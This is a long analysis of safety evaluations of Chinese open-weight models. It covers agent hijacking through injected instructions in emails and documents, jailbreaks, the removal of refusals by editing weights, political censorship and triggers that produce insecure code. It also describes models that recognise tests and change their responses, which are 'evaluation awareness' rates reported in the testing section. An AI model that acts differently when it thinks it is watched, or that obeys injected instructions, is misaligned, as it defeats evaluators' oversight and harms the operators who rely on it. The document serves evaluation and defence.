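Mixed ratings may reflect differences in model size rather than changes in safety between releases. Developers often publish several sizes of a model at once, and a small model may be less safe than a large one released the same day. ChinAI describes the ratings as assessments of coding models, so a high-risk rating may not apply to ordinary chat.

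CAICT also reports that harmful output from a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 rose by 200% under attack. This finding is even harder to use because CAICT doesn't name the model, and the increase could be from 1% to 3% or from 30% to 90%.

Neither CAICT's published ratings nor Neo Research's jailbreak result compares one named Qwen release with the next, so neither shows whether a safety finding about Qwen3 also applies to Qwen3.6-Max.

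### GLM-5.2 and the break in the pattern

In July 2026, CAISI published results for GLM-5.2 that no longer fit the claim that Chinese models are easily hijacked. CAISI ran the model as an agent in a simulated workplace and inserted malicious instructions into made-up emails, calendar entries and documents. The test covered four malicious tasks and three places to insert the instructions.

CAISI chose from 31 publicly available attacks. For each model, task and place, it used one set of scenarios to find the most effective attack, then measured that attack on a separate set. This imitates an attacker who practises before the real attempt, and the separate set keeps lucky practice results from inflating the final score. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

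A serious attacker can design new attacks beyond the public ones, so CAISI also used software that searched for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This test covered only one malicious task and one place for the instructions, so it's weaker evidence than the test with public attacks.

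GLM-5.2 also did fairly well against jailbreaks. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and picked the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests with or without the jailbreak. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, whereas V4 Pro had kept almost all of its capability when jailbroken in Struppek and colleagues' test.

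R1-0528 had complied with 94% of malicious requests under a single common jailbreaking technique. GLM-5.2 mostly refused in a later test, even though that test used the best of 30 jailbreaks and so should have been harder to pass. The two tests used different requests, so the exact difference between the models is unknown, but GLM-5.2 was almost certainly more resistant.

GLM-5.2's safeguards had a large gap. CAISI gave the model ten ExploitBench tasks with no overtly malicious framing, allowing up to 300 turns for each, and it never refused. Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards also allowed exploit development.

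GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test, but much more often than the American ones.

CAISI's report is evidence against a general claim about Chinese models, but it doesn't show whether Z.ai had improved its safeguards, because the comparison left out GLM-5.1.

### Whether GLM-5.3 was less safe than GLM-5.2

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic published much worse results for GLM-5.3. The Japanese technology site ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* reports that the model took part in harmful work 64% of the time when Anthropic used a deceptive prompt. The rate was 92% with a method that requires more control over the model than an ordinary chat window allows, and 100% after Anthropic altered the model's weights to weaken refusals. Anthropic's own model, Claude, did not comply when its safeguards were on.

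CAISI and Anthropic used different attacks, so the gap between these rates and GLM-5.2's mostly successful refusals doesn't show that Z.ai's safeguards collapsed within two months. CAISI chose from existing public jailbreaks and did not modify the weights. The 100% figure is for a model that Z.ai never released, and the 92% figure comes from a kind of access that CAISI's jailbreak test may not have used.

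There is no GLM-5.2 result to compare with even the 64% figure, which comes from a prompt alone. If the same prompt also worked 64% of the time on GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 would be no worse against that attack, but if it worked only 20% of the time, GLM-5.3 would be clearly weaker. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are compatible with either outcome, and ITmedia gives no GLM-5.2 results for any of Anthropic's three attacks.

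The finding that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests seems to have held for GLM-5.3. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that the official GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models.

GLM-5.2's compliance with requests for exploit work seems to have held too. Help Net Security reports that the model refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios. With so few scenarios, the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 20%, if each counts as one independent trial.

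GLM-5.3 probably didn't refuse ExploitBench tasks often, since it couldn't have scored so high if it had. Z.ai had also trained it to find software flaws, and there is little reason to expect such training to make a model refuse similar work.

The table sorts CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2 by what the tests described above show about GLM-5.3.

| Finding about GLM-5.2 | Evidence from GLM-5.3 | Did it hold? |
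|---|---|---|
| Refused most openly malicious cyber requests | Refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models | Probably |
| Never refused agentic exploit development | Refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios | Probably |
| Moderately resistant to public jailbreaks | Complied 64% and 92% of the time under other attacks | Unknown |
| No public hijacking attack succeeded | None | Unknown |
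| Answered sensitive biology questions more often than US models | None | Unknown |

The missing hijacking result matters most to companies that use GLM-5.3 as an agent. Anthropic and Irregular tested whether the model would help attack other systems, but a company that connects it to staff email needs to know whether a stranger's message could take control of it. GLM-5.2's good result does not settle that, because Z.ai repeated the post-training for GLM-5.3, which could have made the model better or worse at ignoring such messages.

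### Safeguards that users can remove

Anyone with enough skill and computing power can remove an open-weight model's trained refusals, because the developer releases the weights, which users can then alter. This safety finding applies to every open-weight release from any company without a new test, however carefully the company trained the refusals.

Anthropic's work on GLM-5.3 confirms that Arditi and colleagues' 2024 finding about removing refusals still applies to this much larger, newer model. ITmedia reports that the altered version refused only about 3% of requests on JailbreakBench, 2% on HarmBench and 12% on StrongREJECT, three public sets of harmful requests. Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to make the change.

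The altered model also remained useful. It did as well as the original on science tests and lost only a few percent on some cyber tests. Kumari likewise reports that it could still perform most normal tasks.

The size of the effect can still vary by version. According to Tom's Hardware, the altered GLM-5.3 refused 6% of harmful requests overall, while GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model in the same line, refused 14% after the same kind of change. Running the full model at a useful speed also takes a great deal of computing power, which limits who can use an altered copy.

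Removing refusals gives a user only the abilities that the model already has. R1 without refusals would still be a poor hacking tool compared with GLM-5.3. If Moonshot left most of the dangerous cyber material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, removing its refusals wouldn't put that material back. The danger an altered model poses therefore depends on its capabilities, which need to be tested again for each version.

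Developers can't fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Struppek and colleagues point out that a jailbreak can keep working on those copies indefinitely. DeepSeek could train a later V4 Pro to resist the jailbreak from V3.2, but anyone who still had the preview could keep using the jailbreak on it. The finding would then be out of date for DeepSeek's API but still true of the preview's weights.

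Hijacking is different because the person running the model is usually the victim and has no reason to remove its defences. A company can keep the original weights, add its own filters and limit what the agent may do. Whether GLM-5.3 resists hijacking as well as GLM-5.2 did therefore depends on its post-training, even though users can alter the weights.

The risk that someone will remove a model's refusals depends on whether its weights are public, not on whether the model is Chinese. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, one of the American models in CAISI's 2025 comparison, so the risk applies equally to that model. It doesn't apply to Alibaba's Qwen4-Max as long as Alibaba keeps the weights closed.

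## Whether findings on political censorship held

A Chinese model asked about Taiwan or the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square may refuse, dodge the question or repeat the government's position. Testers tend to call all three censorship, but they don't all count the same ones. A new release that refuses where the previous one repeated the government's position can therefore look less censored on one test and more censored on another.

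### How CAISI scores a model

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek used 190 questions in English and Chinese, according to the technology site iHLS. CAISI attached a list of Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points to its questions and checked which of them each answer supported. The "CCP alignment score" is an average over all the questions:

score = average of (talking points the answer supports ÷ talking points flagged for that question)

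If CAISI flagged four talking points for a question and the answer supports one, that question contributes 25%. An outright refusal supports none, so it contributes 0% under this definition, although most people would call it censorship.

NIST reported that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as the US models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives V3.1's scores as 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the US models. NIST's CAISI ran the model weights itself, so filters in DeepSeek's app did not affect the results.

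Someone has to decide which narratives are misleading, and CAISI isn't a neutral party. It is part of the Commerce Department, which was already scoring Chinese models on how closely they matched CCP positions in July 2025, according to a memo obtained by Reuters and described by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. CAISI's lack of neutrality matters more when comparing Chinese models with American ones than when comparing two DeepSeek versions, since both versions are tested against the same list of narratives.

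### The enlarged question set

CAISI had added questions and talking points by December 2025, when it published its results for Kimi K2 Thinking. It also reported scores in Spanish and Arabic.

| Model | Question set | Chinese | English | Spanish and Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | September | 12% | 5% | – |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | December | About 26% | – | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December | About 26% | 7% | Minimal |

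CAISI called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested. K2 Thinking was equally censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in the other three languages tested, so a company that tested it only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

K2 Thinking may have been twice as censored as V3.1, as the Chinese column suggests, but CAISI warned that scores from the two question sets aren't directly comparable. More sensitive questions would raise the average for any model that follows the official line. New talking points can also change the score of an unchanged answer. If CAISI adds two talking points to the question in the example above and the answer supports neither, its score falls from 25% to 17%.

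Versions can be compared more reliably if the old ones are run on the new questions. CAISI did this for R1 and R1-0528, and NIST shows their new scores in a chart beside those of K2 Thinking and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B. R1 and Qwen3-Next-80B appear only as bars without stated values, but CAISI ranks both as less censored than R1-0528. Because CAISI used the same questions for both versions of R1, the ranking is good evidence that the May 2025 update made the model more censored.

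V3.1 is missing from the December chart, so the series doesn't show what happened just after R1-0528. CAISI had tested V3.1 by then, so its ranking implies that V3.1 was less censored than R1-0528, but not by how much. CAISI could still fill the gap by running V3.1's weights on the larger question set. It could also report K2 Thinking's score on the original 190 questions with the original talking points, which would need no new run if it kept the answers.

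### R1 and R1-0528 on SpeechMap's questions

An earlier, separate test showed the same change in DeepSeek's models. SpeechMap, a project that compares how AI models treat controversial subjects, asked several Chinese models 50 questions in English, Chinese and Finnish on topics sensitive in China. It used another AI model to classify the answers as complete, evasive or refused.

China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, analysed the results and found that, in Chinese, V3 gave complete answers to 52% of the questions, R1 to 30% and R1-0528 to 2%. The fall from 15 complete answers for R1 to one for R1-0528 is far too large to be chance. V3-0324 was also more evasive than V3.

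R1-0528 usually answered, mostly in stock phrases, such as that Tibet is "an inalienable part of China". SpeechMap counts such an answer as evasive, and CAISI would presumably count it as support for a talking point. The two tests therefore measured the same behaviour in different ways, and both showed it changing in the same direction.

In English, though, China Media Project found R1-0528 slightly more open than R1. SpeechMap's developer made no exception for English, calling R1-0528 "the most censored DeepSeek model yet for criticism of the Chinese government", as *DeepSeek's updated R1 AI model is more censored, test finds* reports. The developer may have used different questions. At least one result held in both languages, as both versions repeated the claim that the Indian-administered territory of Arunachal Pradesh has belonged to China since ancient times.

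Reporters Without Borders, however, got almost the same answers in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin when it put more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics to the DeepSeek, Qwen and Ernie chatbots for *Controlling information in the age of AI*. Its topics may have been more sensitive than CAISI's. The chatbots may also have had filters of the kind that *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines, while CAISI tested only the weights.

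### DeepSeek's later versions, Qwen and Kimi

The evidence on releases after R1-0528 is patchier, partly because studies don't always identify the version they tested. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty. R1 failed all ten in Chinese, while "DeepSeek Chat" passed five. The study describes DeepSeek Chat as R1's predecessor and suggests that better reasoning came with more thorough censorship.

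That order may be wrong. DeepSeek reuses the name "deepseek-chat" for new versions, and from August 2025 the name referred to V3.1 and then to later releases. If the researchers used the API that autumn or later, they compared R1 with one of its successors, and the result would suggest that censorship about Taiwan had eased.

JadeGate's *What Chinese LLMs Censor (And What They Don't)* reproduces figures from a test called ChinaBench, in which V3.2 refused 92% of questions and evaded the other 8%. JadeGate is a weak source, so these figures need checking. If they are right, V3.2 would do badly on SpeechMap's count of complete answers but could get a very low CCP alignment score, because refusals don't contain talking points.

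Refusals are also an unreliable sign of Chinese censorship in particular. *Model Audit*, which compares how favourably models describe countries when prompted in different languages, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of prompts and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%.

The most useful comparison of an old DeepSeek model with a recent one is in Ozerov's *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Vals AI, 2026). Ozerov asked 25 models, including R1 and V4.1 Flash, hundreds of politically sensitive questions and rated the answers from least to most pro-China. R1 is first in the chart, which appears to run from the most pro-China model down, and V4.1 Flash is fifth, after Qwen3.8 Max, Tencent's Hy4 Preview and Kimi K3.

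DeepSeek's models may thus have become less pro-China in the 20 months after R1, though V4.1 Flash still ranked as more pro-China than all the American models. The size of the change depends on how refusals are counted, because V4.1 Flash often refuses to answer. Ozerov's chart lets readers count refusals as neutral, count them as fully pro-China or leave them out. Counting them as neutral would make V4.1 Flash look less pro-China than it is. The chart labels the older model only "DeepSeek R1", so readers may not know which of the two R1 versions it represents.

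Small changes in the test setup also changed the results. Telling a model it was working inside a US company generally made its answers less pro-China, and so did running Chinese models in software for coding agents. When models had to answer yes or no, the results sometimes changed substantially, and the models more often reasoned about what response was expected.

The published results for Qwen and Kimi suggest that a pro-China lean is common in both lines, but they can't show whether it grew or shrank between releases, because each study tested a different model with its own questions. For Qwen, CAISI scored Qwen3-Next-80B, the Taiwan study failed Qwen3 Max on all ten questions in both languages, and Ozerov ranked Qwen3.8 Max second. These models differ in size as well as age. For Kimi, CAISI tested K2 Thinking, ChinaBench tested K2.5, and Ozerov tested K3.

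### Political words and insecure code

Political training may also affect work unrelated to politics. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), from the American security company CrowdStrike, reports that R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned certain groups and places. CrowdStrike ran the original R1 weights without any outside filter.

The researchers gave 50 coding tasks to R1 and varied one line of its instructions. They might tell R1, for example, that it was writing code for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan or for a financial institution based in Tibet. They tried 121 variants of the line and ran each task five times per variant, for 30,250 responses in all. Another AI model graded the code. In a sample of 85 responses, it agreed with a human 91% of the time on whether the code was vulnerable.

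Without such a line, 19% of R1's code was vulnerable. The figure rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but its figures show an increase of 43%, or about eight percentage points. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sometimes after planning the whole answer in its reasoning.

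The Tibet figure is weak evidence on its own. Each variant produced 250 responses, and two sets of that size would differ by eight points by chance about one time in 30. Among 121 variants, chance should produce a few such differences even if the words had no effect. CrowdStrike's stronger evidence is that Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong all led to significantly worse code, and that the refusals are too frequent to be an accident.

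No one seems to have published a repeat of the test on R1-0528 or any later version. CrowdStrike says that later DeepSeek models, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 might have similar biases, but gives no results for them. A company using V4.1-Flash to write code therefore has a reason to test for the effect but no evidence that it exists in that model.

Repeating the test would take fairly few resources. CrowdStrike published its list of variants, but its post describes the coding tasks only by category, so a new tester would have to write tasks and run both R1 and its successor on them. Detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% with 80% probability takes about 410 independent responses with the political line and 410 without it. CrowdStrike had only 250 for each variant, and five answers to the same task aren't fully independent.

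### Legal duties and training data

One possible explanation for a pro-China lean that lasts from one version to the next is Chinese law. China's rules require generative AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", as CrowdStrike notes. The rules apply to every new release that a developer offers to the public there, even if its base model was trained from scratch. This explanation is consistent with V4.1 Flash, which has a different architecture from R1 but still leans towards China.

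Some of the behaviour also looks deliberate. CEIAS, a Central European think tank on Asia, describes a China Media Project investigation into the instructions Qwen3 seems to follow internally. For questions about China, the model produced rules such as "Avoid any negative or critical statements". For questions about the United States, Kenya or Belgium, it produced rules to be neutral and objective. These may not be the rules the model actually follows, but training on web text would be unlikely to produce such a clear difference between China and the other countries.

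The other explanation is training data. Chinese text includes a great deal of state media, and a model trained on it may repeat its views without anyone intending that. Ozerov found that most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, which agrees with a 2026 study in *Nature* by Waight and colleagues. Fortune (2026) notes that the evidence doesn't show Beijing deliberately manipulating American models.

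Training data probably explains part of the language gap, but the gap was much larger in Chinese models. Complete answers in Chinese also fell from 52% with V3 to 2% with R1-0528. The two models share a base model, so data from the main training run can't explain the drop, and post-training must have caused nearly all of it.

The law alone doesn't explain the drop either, because the rules date from 2023, before any of these models came out. China Media Project suggests that officials took more interest in DeepSeek once R1 became famous, noting that DeepSeek's chief executive met Premier Li Qiang in January 2025 and that 72 local governments were adapting the company's model by the end of February. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence doesn't establish that anyone asked DeepSeek for the change.

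Companies under the same law also produce quite different models. The German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics, and the share of balanced answers ranged from 17% to 41%, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). When Ozerov asked GLM-5.3 Flash in English whether China violates human rights, its answer began with "Yes". The law is a good reason to expect some censorship in the next Chinese release, especially in Chinese, but it doesn't reliably predict how much the model will censor or whether it will refuse to answer or repeat official phrases.

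Political behaviour can also pass to models that other companies build from Chinese ones, though not reliably. CrowdStrike found the same coding bias, often stronger, in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. Llama is American, so the bias probably came from those answers and not from the base model.

The San Francisco company CTGT got a different result when it trained a model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that V4 Flash responded that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while CTGT's model responded that evidence shows the state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT built its model for financial work, so the training answers may have contained little about politics.

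This matters most for the Qwen line. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that 39% of the fine-tuned models (existing models that someone has trained further) created on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025 were based on Qwen. Ozerov found that some of these models were less pro-China than the original, but that the original's lean could persist.

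## Building and reading a repeatable test suite

Testers could settle many of the open questions about GLM-5.3 and V4.1-Flash by running the same tests on each model and its predecessor. Software engineers call a set of tests that they rerun on every release a regression suite. The tester runs it the same way each time and records the configuration.

A suite that never changed would soon lose its value, because public tasks end up in training data, good models approach the maximum score, and attackers keep finding new jailbreaks. The table shows what can stay the same in each part of a suite.

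| Part | Purpose | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed core | Comparing each version directly with the last | Tasks, prompts and scoring |
| Private portion | Checking that gains extend to tasks the developer hasn't seen | Tasks, for as long as they stay secret |
| Harder tasks | Leaving room for better models to improve | At least one model that has taken both the old and the new tasks |
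| New attacks | Measuring resistance to an attacker who adapts | The search method and the number of tries |

### The fixed core

*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes a good fixed core of tests. The developers gave every model the same 88 safety tasks in English, which produced 16,458 scored answers per model. They tested the family's predecessor, K2-V2, the same way, along with Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Flash. The developers were testing their own models, but readers can compare K2-Horizon with K2-V2 directly because both went through the same process.

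The K2-Horizon team also ran 311 agent tasks, using the same agent software for every model. The tasks included hijacking attempts, openly malicious requests and ordinary harmless work. The harmless tasks matter because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect safety score.

Another AI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, graded the answers to the 88 chat tasks. If its developer changes or withdraws it before the next release, the scores may change even if the tested models behave the same. Testers who keep the old answers can have the new grader mark them again, which is much cheaper than rerunning the old model. Rerunning the old model in full is better, because it also reveals changes in the test software.

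Results for different kinds of behaviour should stay separate. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, regularly evaluates leading models on its own risk-monitoring platform. In May 2026 its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that in the latest quarter safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. A single average of these results would have looked like a small general improvement.

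### Why old jailbreaks flatter a new version

Rerunning only the jailbreaks that worked on GLM-5.2 would probably make GLM-5.3 look more resistant than it is, since the tester chose them for beating the older model.

Suppose one jailbreak in a set of 31 works on the old version 60% of the time, and the other 30 each work 10% of the time. On the new version, that jailbreak works only 10% of the time, and one of the others works 60% of the time. An attacker who tries all 31 does equally well against both versions, but a tester who reruns only the jailbreak that worked best on the old version reports a fall from 60% to 10%.

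Developers can also train a model to refuse well-known jailbreaks. The cloud company Ubicloud tried stored attacks from the public collection JailbreakBench on four models, and three resisted every attack. Ubicloud describes jailbreak resistance on such tests as close to saturation. A successor to one of those three models couldn't score any better, and a perfect score would be weak evidence that it resists attacks outside the collection.

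CAISI avoids this problem by looking for the best hijacking attack on each model separately. When its software searched for tailored attacks, CAISI tracked the success rate of the best one as the number of candidates grew. It ran the whole search five times per model because one search may, by chance, find a better attack than another.

A tester can use the same method on two versions and compare the results after trying an equal number of candidate attacks on each. If the best of 50 candidates works 20% of the time on the old version and 45% on the new one, the new version is easier to hijack for an attacker willing to try 50 attacks.

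Stored attacks still make a good first check, as Struppek and colleagues showed with the old V3.2 jailbreak. The families of "universal" attacks from the hijacking contest that CAISI helped analyse are also a sensible place to start, because they often worked across several models and settings. More capable models were not consistently harder to hijack in that contest, so a successor's better capability scores are no reason to skip the search.

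### Public tasks in the training data

A developer may train a new release on text that didn't exist when its predecessor came out, including public test tasks and their solutions. A fixed public test can therefore get easier from one version to the next even if the models' underlying ability stays the same. The risk is smaller when two versions share a base model, but the developer can still add test-like tasks in post-training.

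Exposure to public tasks may help explain why V4 Pro looked level with the best American models on DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks but about eight months behind on CAISI's. Comparing scores on two of CAISI's software tests, the public SWE-Bench Verified and the non-public PortBench, allows a rough check. In PortBench, the model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. The scores below, in percent, come from NIST and, for GLM-5.2, from CAISI.

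| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79 | 60 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74 | 44 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73 | 41 |

The two Chinese models trail Opus 4.6 by four or five points on the public test and by 16 to 18 on the private one, PortBench. Exposure to the public tasks could explain the difference. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini shows the same pattern, so PortBench may just separate stronger and weaker models more widely.

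DeepSeek could also have got its flattering comparison without any exposure, by reporting only the tests on which V4 Pro did well. A regression suite needs a list of tests fixed in advance, as CAISI's was. Otherwise, the tester may be tempted to drop a test on which the new version does unexpectedly well or badly.

To measure exposure, a tester can write fresh tasks that resemble the public ones and run both versions of the model on both sets. If the old version scores 60% on the public tasks and 58% on the fresh ones, and the new version scores 75% and 64%, the gain is 15 points on the public set and six on the fresh set, so about nine points of the public gain may come from exposure. The two sets needn't be equally hard, because the tester compares gains rather than scores.

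Private tasks stay private only if the tester controls where they go. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers, so the tasks didn't go to DeepSeek or Z.ai. It reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. The ARC Prize Foundation calls one of its test sets "semi-private" because a few third parties may have seen the tasks. Testers can run a closed model such as Qwen4-Max only through a hosted service, so they should treat any private tasks they use on it as possibly exposed.

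### Answers from memory

A model can also remember material that was never part of a test. The company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. A model that remembers the original code can find the flaw by comparing the two versions, without analysing the program. Help Net Security reports that code reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined.

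GLM-5.3 might have solved many of those tasks anyway. In some runs the remembered code gave it an early clue, while in others it only supported a finding the model had already reached. Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the code is already in the weights.

Recall is a particular problem when testers compare versions, because the newer one may have memorized more. Suppose an old version solves 20 of 100 tasks, eight of them with memorized code, and a new version solves 40, 32 of them with memorized code. The total has doubled, but the number of tasks solved without any sign of recall has fallen from 12 to eight. The second count may understate the new version's ability, since it might have solved some of the 32 without recall. Testers should publish both counts and add tasks with newly written code.

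To get both counts, the tester has to read transcripts as well as final answers, or have another model read them, as Irregular did. Help Net Security gives no recall figure for GLM-5.2, so it isn't clear how much of GLM-5.3's improvement at finding flaws depends on memory.

### Models that recognise a test

Models other than V4.1-Flash-1017 also seem to recognise tests. Neo Research, the Singapore lab, measured how often this happens, using a version of an Anthropic test that puts the model in a fictional situation where its goals or its continued operation are under threat. The Next Web gives these rates:

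| Model | Evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Nearly 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60% |
| GLM 5.1 | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17% |

According to The Next Web, Kimi K2.6's 60% figure means that the model recognised the test and changed its responses. *Evaluating AI That Outgrows Our Tests*, the announcement of a talk on the research, states only that the model "exhibited evaluation awareness in 60% of test instances". The narrower reading is safer because a model can remark that a scenario looks artificial without changing how it acts.

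The researchers attribute V4 Pro's low rate to weaker reasoning. If they are right, a later DeepSeek model that reasons better may recognise more tests, and evaluators can't assume that Neo Research's figures will hold for GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 either.

A new version that recognises tests more often can look safer even if its behaviour hasn't changed. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the runs in which it recognises the test and 10% of the others. If the old version recognises the test in 20% of runs, it misbehaves in 8.4% of runs overall. A successor that recognises the test in 60% of runs misbehaves in 5.2%, even though it is just as likely to misbehave when it thinks the scenario is real.

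Testers should therefore report the recognition rate next to each safety score, and give separate results for runs in which the model did and didn't mention being tested. This comparison is imperfect because the scenarios that look most artificial may differ in other ways. With open weights, a tester can also delete the remark about being tested from the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. Neither method catches a model that recognises the test without writing that it has.

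### Whether outsiders can trust private tests

Secrecy keeps tasks out of training data but also stops other people from checking them. An outsider can't tell whether the tasks in PortBench are fair, whether the scoring works or whether CAISI, an American agency, has chosen problems that suit American models. CAISI's political brief makes that last worry reasonable.

Independent testers with their own tasks can partly check CAISI's results. On short cyber tasks, UK AISI found GLM-5.2 about level with Claude Opus 4.6, as CAISI did. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) placed the model in a similar range to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found it less reliable. The three testers would be unlikely to agree so closely if CAISI's tasks were badly skewed, but all are from the US or allied countries, and CAISI and UK AISI sometimes work together.

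Part of CAISI's private evidence also came from someone else's tasks, since the ARC Prize Foundation wrote the semi-private test of abstract reasoning.

A tester can earn more trust without revealing the full task set by publishing a few sample tasks and, before testing starts, a hash of the complete set. When it retires the set, it can release all of it, so anyone can check it against the hash and rerun the tasks on any open-weight model whose weights they have kept. Until then, readers should give more weight to a private result if the public part of the same suite supports the same conclusion.

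### One scale for models and tasks

Over time a suite collects results from many models on many tests, and few models will have taken all of them. CAISI combines such results with item response theory (IRT), a method from the study of human exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability p that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

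A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of succeeding. The chance approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty and 0% as it falls below. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded successes and failures. CAISI's overall estimate for GLM-5.2 used 15 benchmarks and 35 models.

CAISI converts abilities to a points scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. On it, 400 points multiply the odds of success by 10, where the odds are p / (1 − p). In general:

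new odds = old odds × 10^(gain in points / 400)

A gain of 200 points multiplies the odds by about 3.2. If the old version solves a task 20% of the time, its odds are 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. The new version's odds are about 0.79, which is a 44% chance.

NIST lists V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task 5% of the time, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a 43% chance, and if V4 Pro solves it 95% of the time, GPT-5.5's chance is 99.6%. The same difference in ability is therefore much harder to see on easy tasks than on hard ones. Both models scored 96% on PUMaC 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems.

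The factor of 14 doesn't apply to a benchmark's total score. On CAISI's hacking puzzles, V4 Pro scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were about five times as high. The ratio is smaller than 14 partly because a benchmark also contains tasks that both models nearly always solve and tasks that neither can.

### Linking new tasks to old ones

Z.ai's results for GLM-5.3 show why a suite needs harder tasks. The model scored seven points higher than GLM-5.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while on version 3.0 KrASIA reports a rise from 4.6% to 28.3%. A tester who ran only the older version could have concluded that the model's command-line skills had hardly changed.

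The new tasks also need a link to the old ones, such as a model tested on both. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 31.2% on version 4.0. If all the tasks within each version were equally hard, those in version 4.0 would be about 530 points harder than those in version 2.1.

V4.1-Flash-1017 scored 42.3% on version 4.0, which puts it about 83 points above V4.1-Flash. The formula then gives an estimate of about 94% for its missing score on version 2.1. This estimate is rough because tasks in a real test vary in difficulty and a single linking model may be unusually good at one of the two tests. Using several linking models would make it more reliable.

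CAISI links its old and new cyber tests in a similar way. Its fit still includes results from Cybench and CVE-Bench, which CAISI used on DeepSeek's 2025 models, along with newer tests such as ExploitBench.

### Estimated scores and wide intervals

Evaluators can also use IRT to estimate scores for tasks that a model never attempted, as CAISI did for some of V4 Pro's hacking puzzles. They usually calculate the model's ability from the tasks it tried, then use that ability and the difficulty of each missing task to calculate its chance of success. A model rated 800 would have chances of 76%, 50% and 24% on three missing tasks rated 600, 800 and 1,000, or 1.5 expected successes in total.

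Such an estimate saves computing time, but it assumes that the model does as well on the missing tasks as its general ability predicts. A tester wants to check that assumption in a new version, which may have improved at one kind of task and not another. CAISI marks V4 Pro's 32% as an estimate but gives no margin of error, while GLM-5.2's measured score on the same test is 39.3 ± 2.9. An estimated score is good enough for a rough ranking but not for deciding whether an old finding still holds.

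UK AISI and CAISI calculated Kimi K3's cyber rating from ExploitBench alone, which has 41 tasks, and warned that its confidence interval was wider than those of other models. GLM-5.2 had also taken the 285 hacking puzzles, for a total of 326 tasks. If all tasks were equally informative, Kimi K3's interval would be almost three times as wide as GLM-5.2's.

The wide interval accounts for the small number of tasks, but not for the possibility that K3 is better or worse at writing exploits than at other cyber work. More tasks of the same kind would narrow the interval but wouldn't test for this difference.

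### A gain in one field

Using a single ability rating means assuming that a model gets better at everything at once, but according to Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 didn't. The table converts its gains over GLM-5.2 to points, again treating all tasks in a test as equally hard.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Approximate gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 4.6 | 28.3 | 365 |
| ExploitBench | 24.4 | 54.4 | 230 |
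| DeepSWE v1.1 | 46.2 | 66.9 | 150 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 23.8 | 28.5 | 40 |

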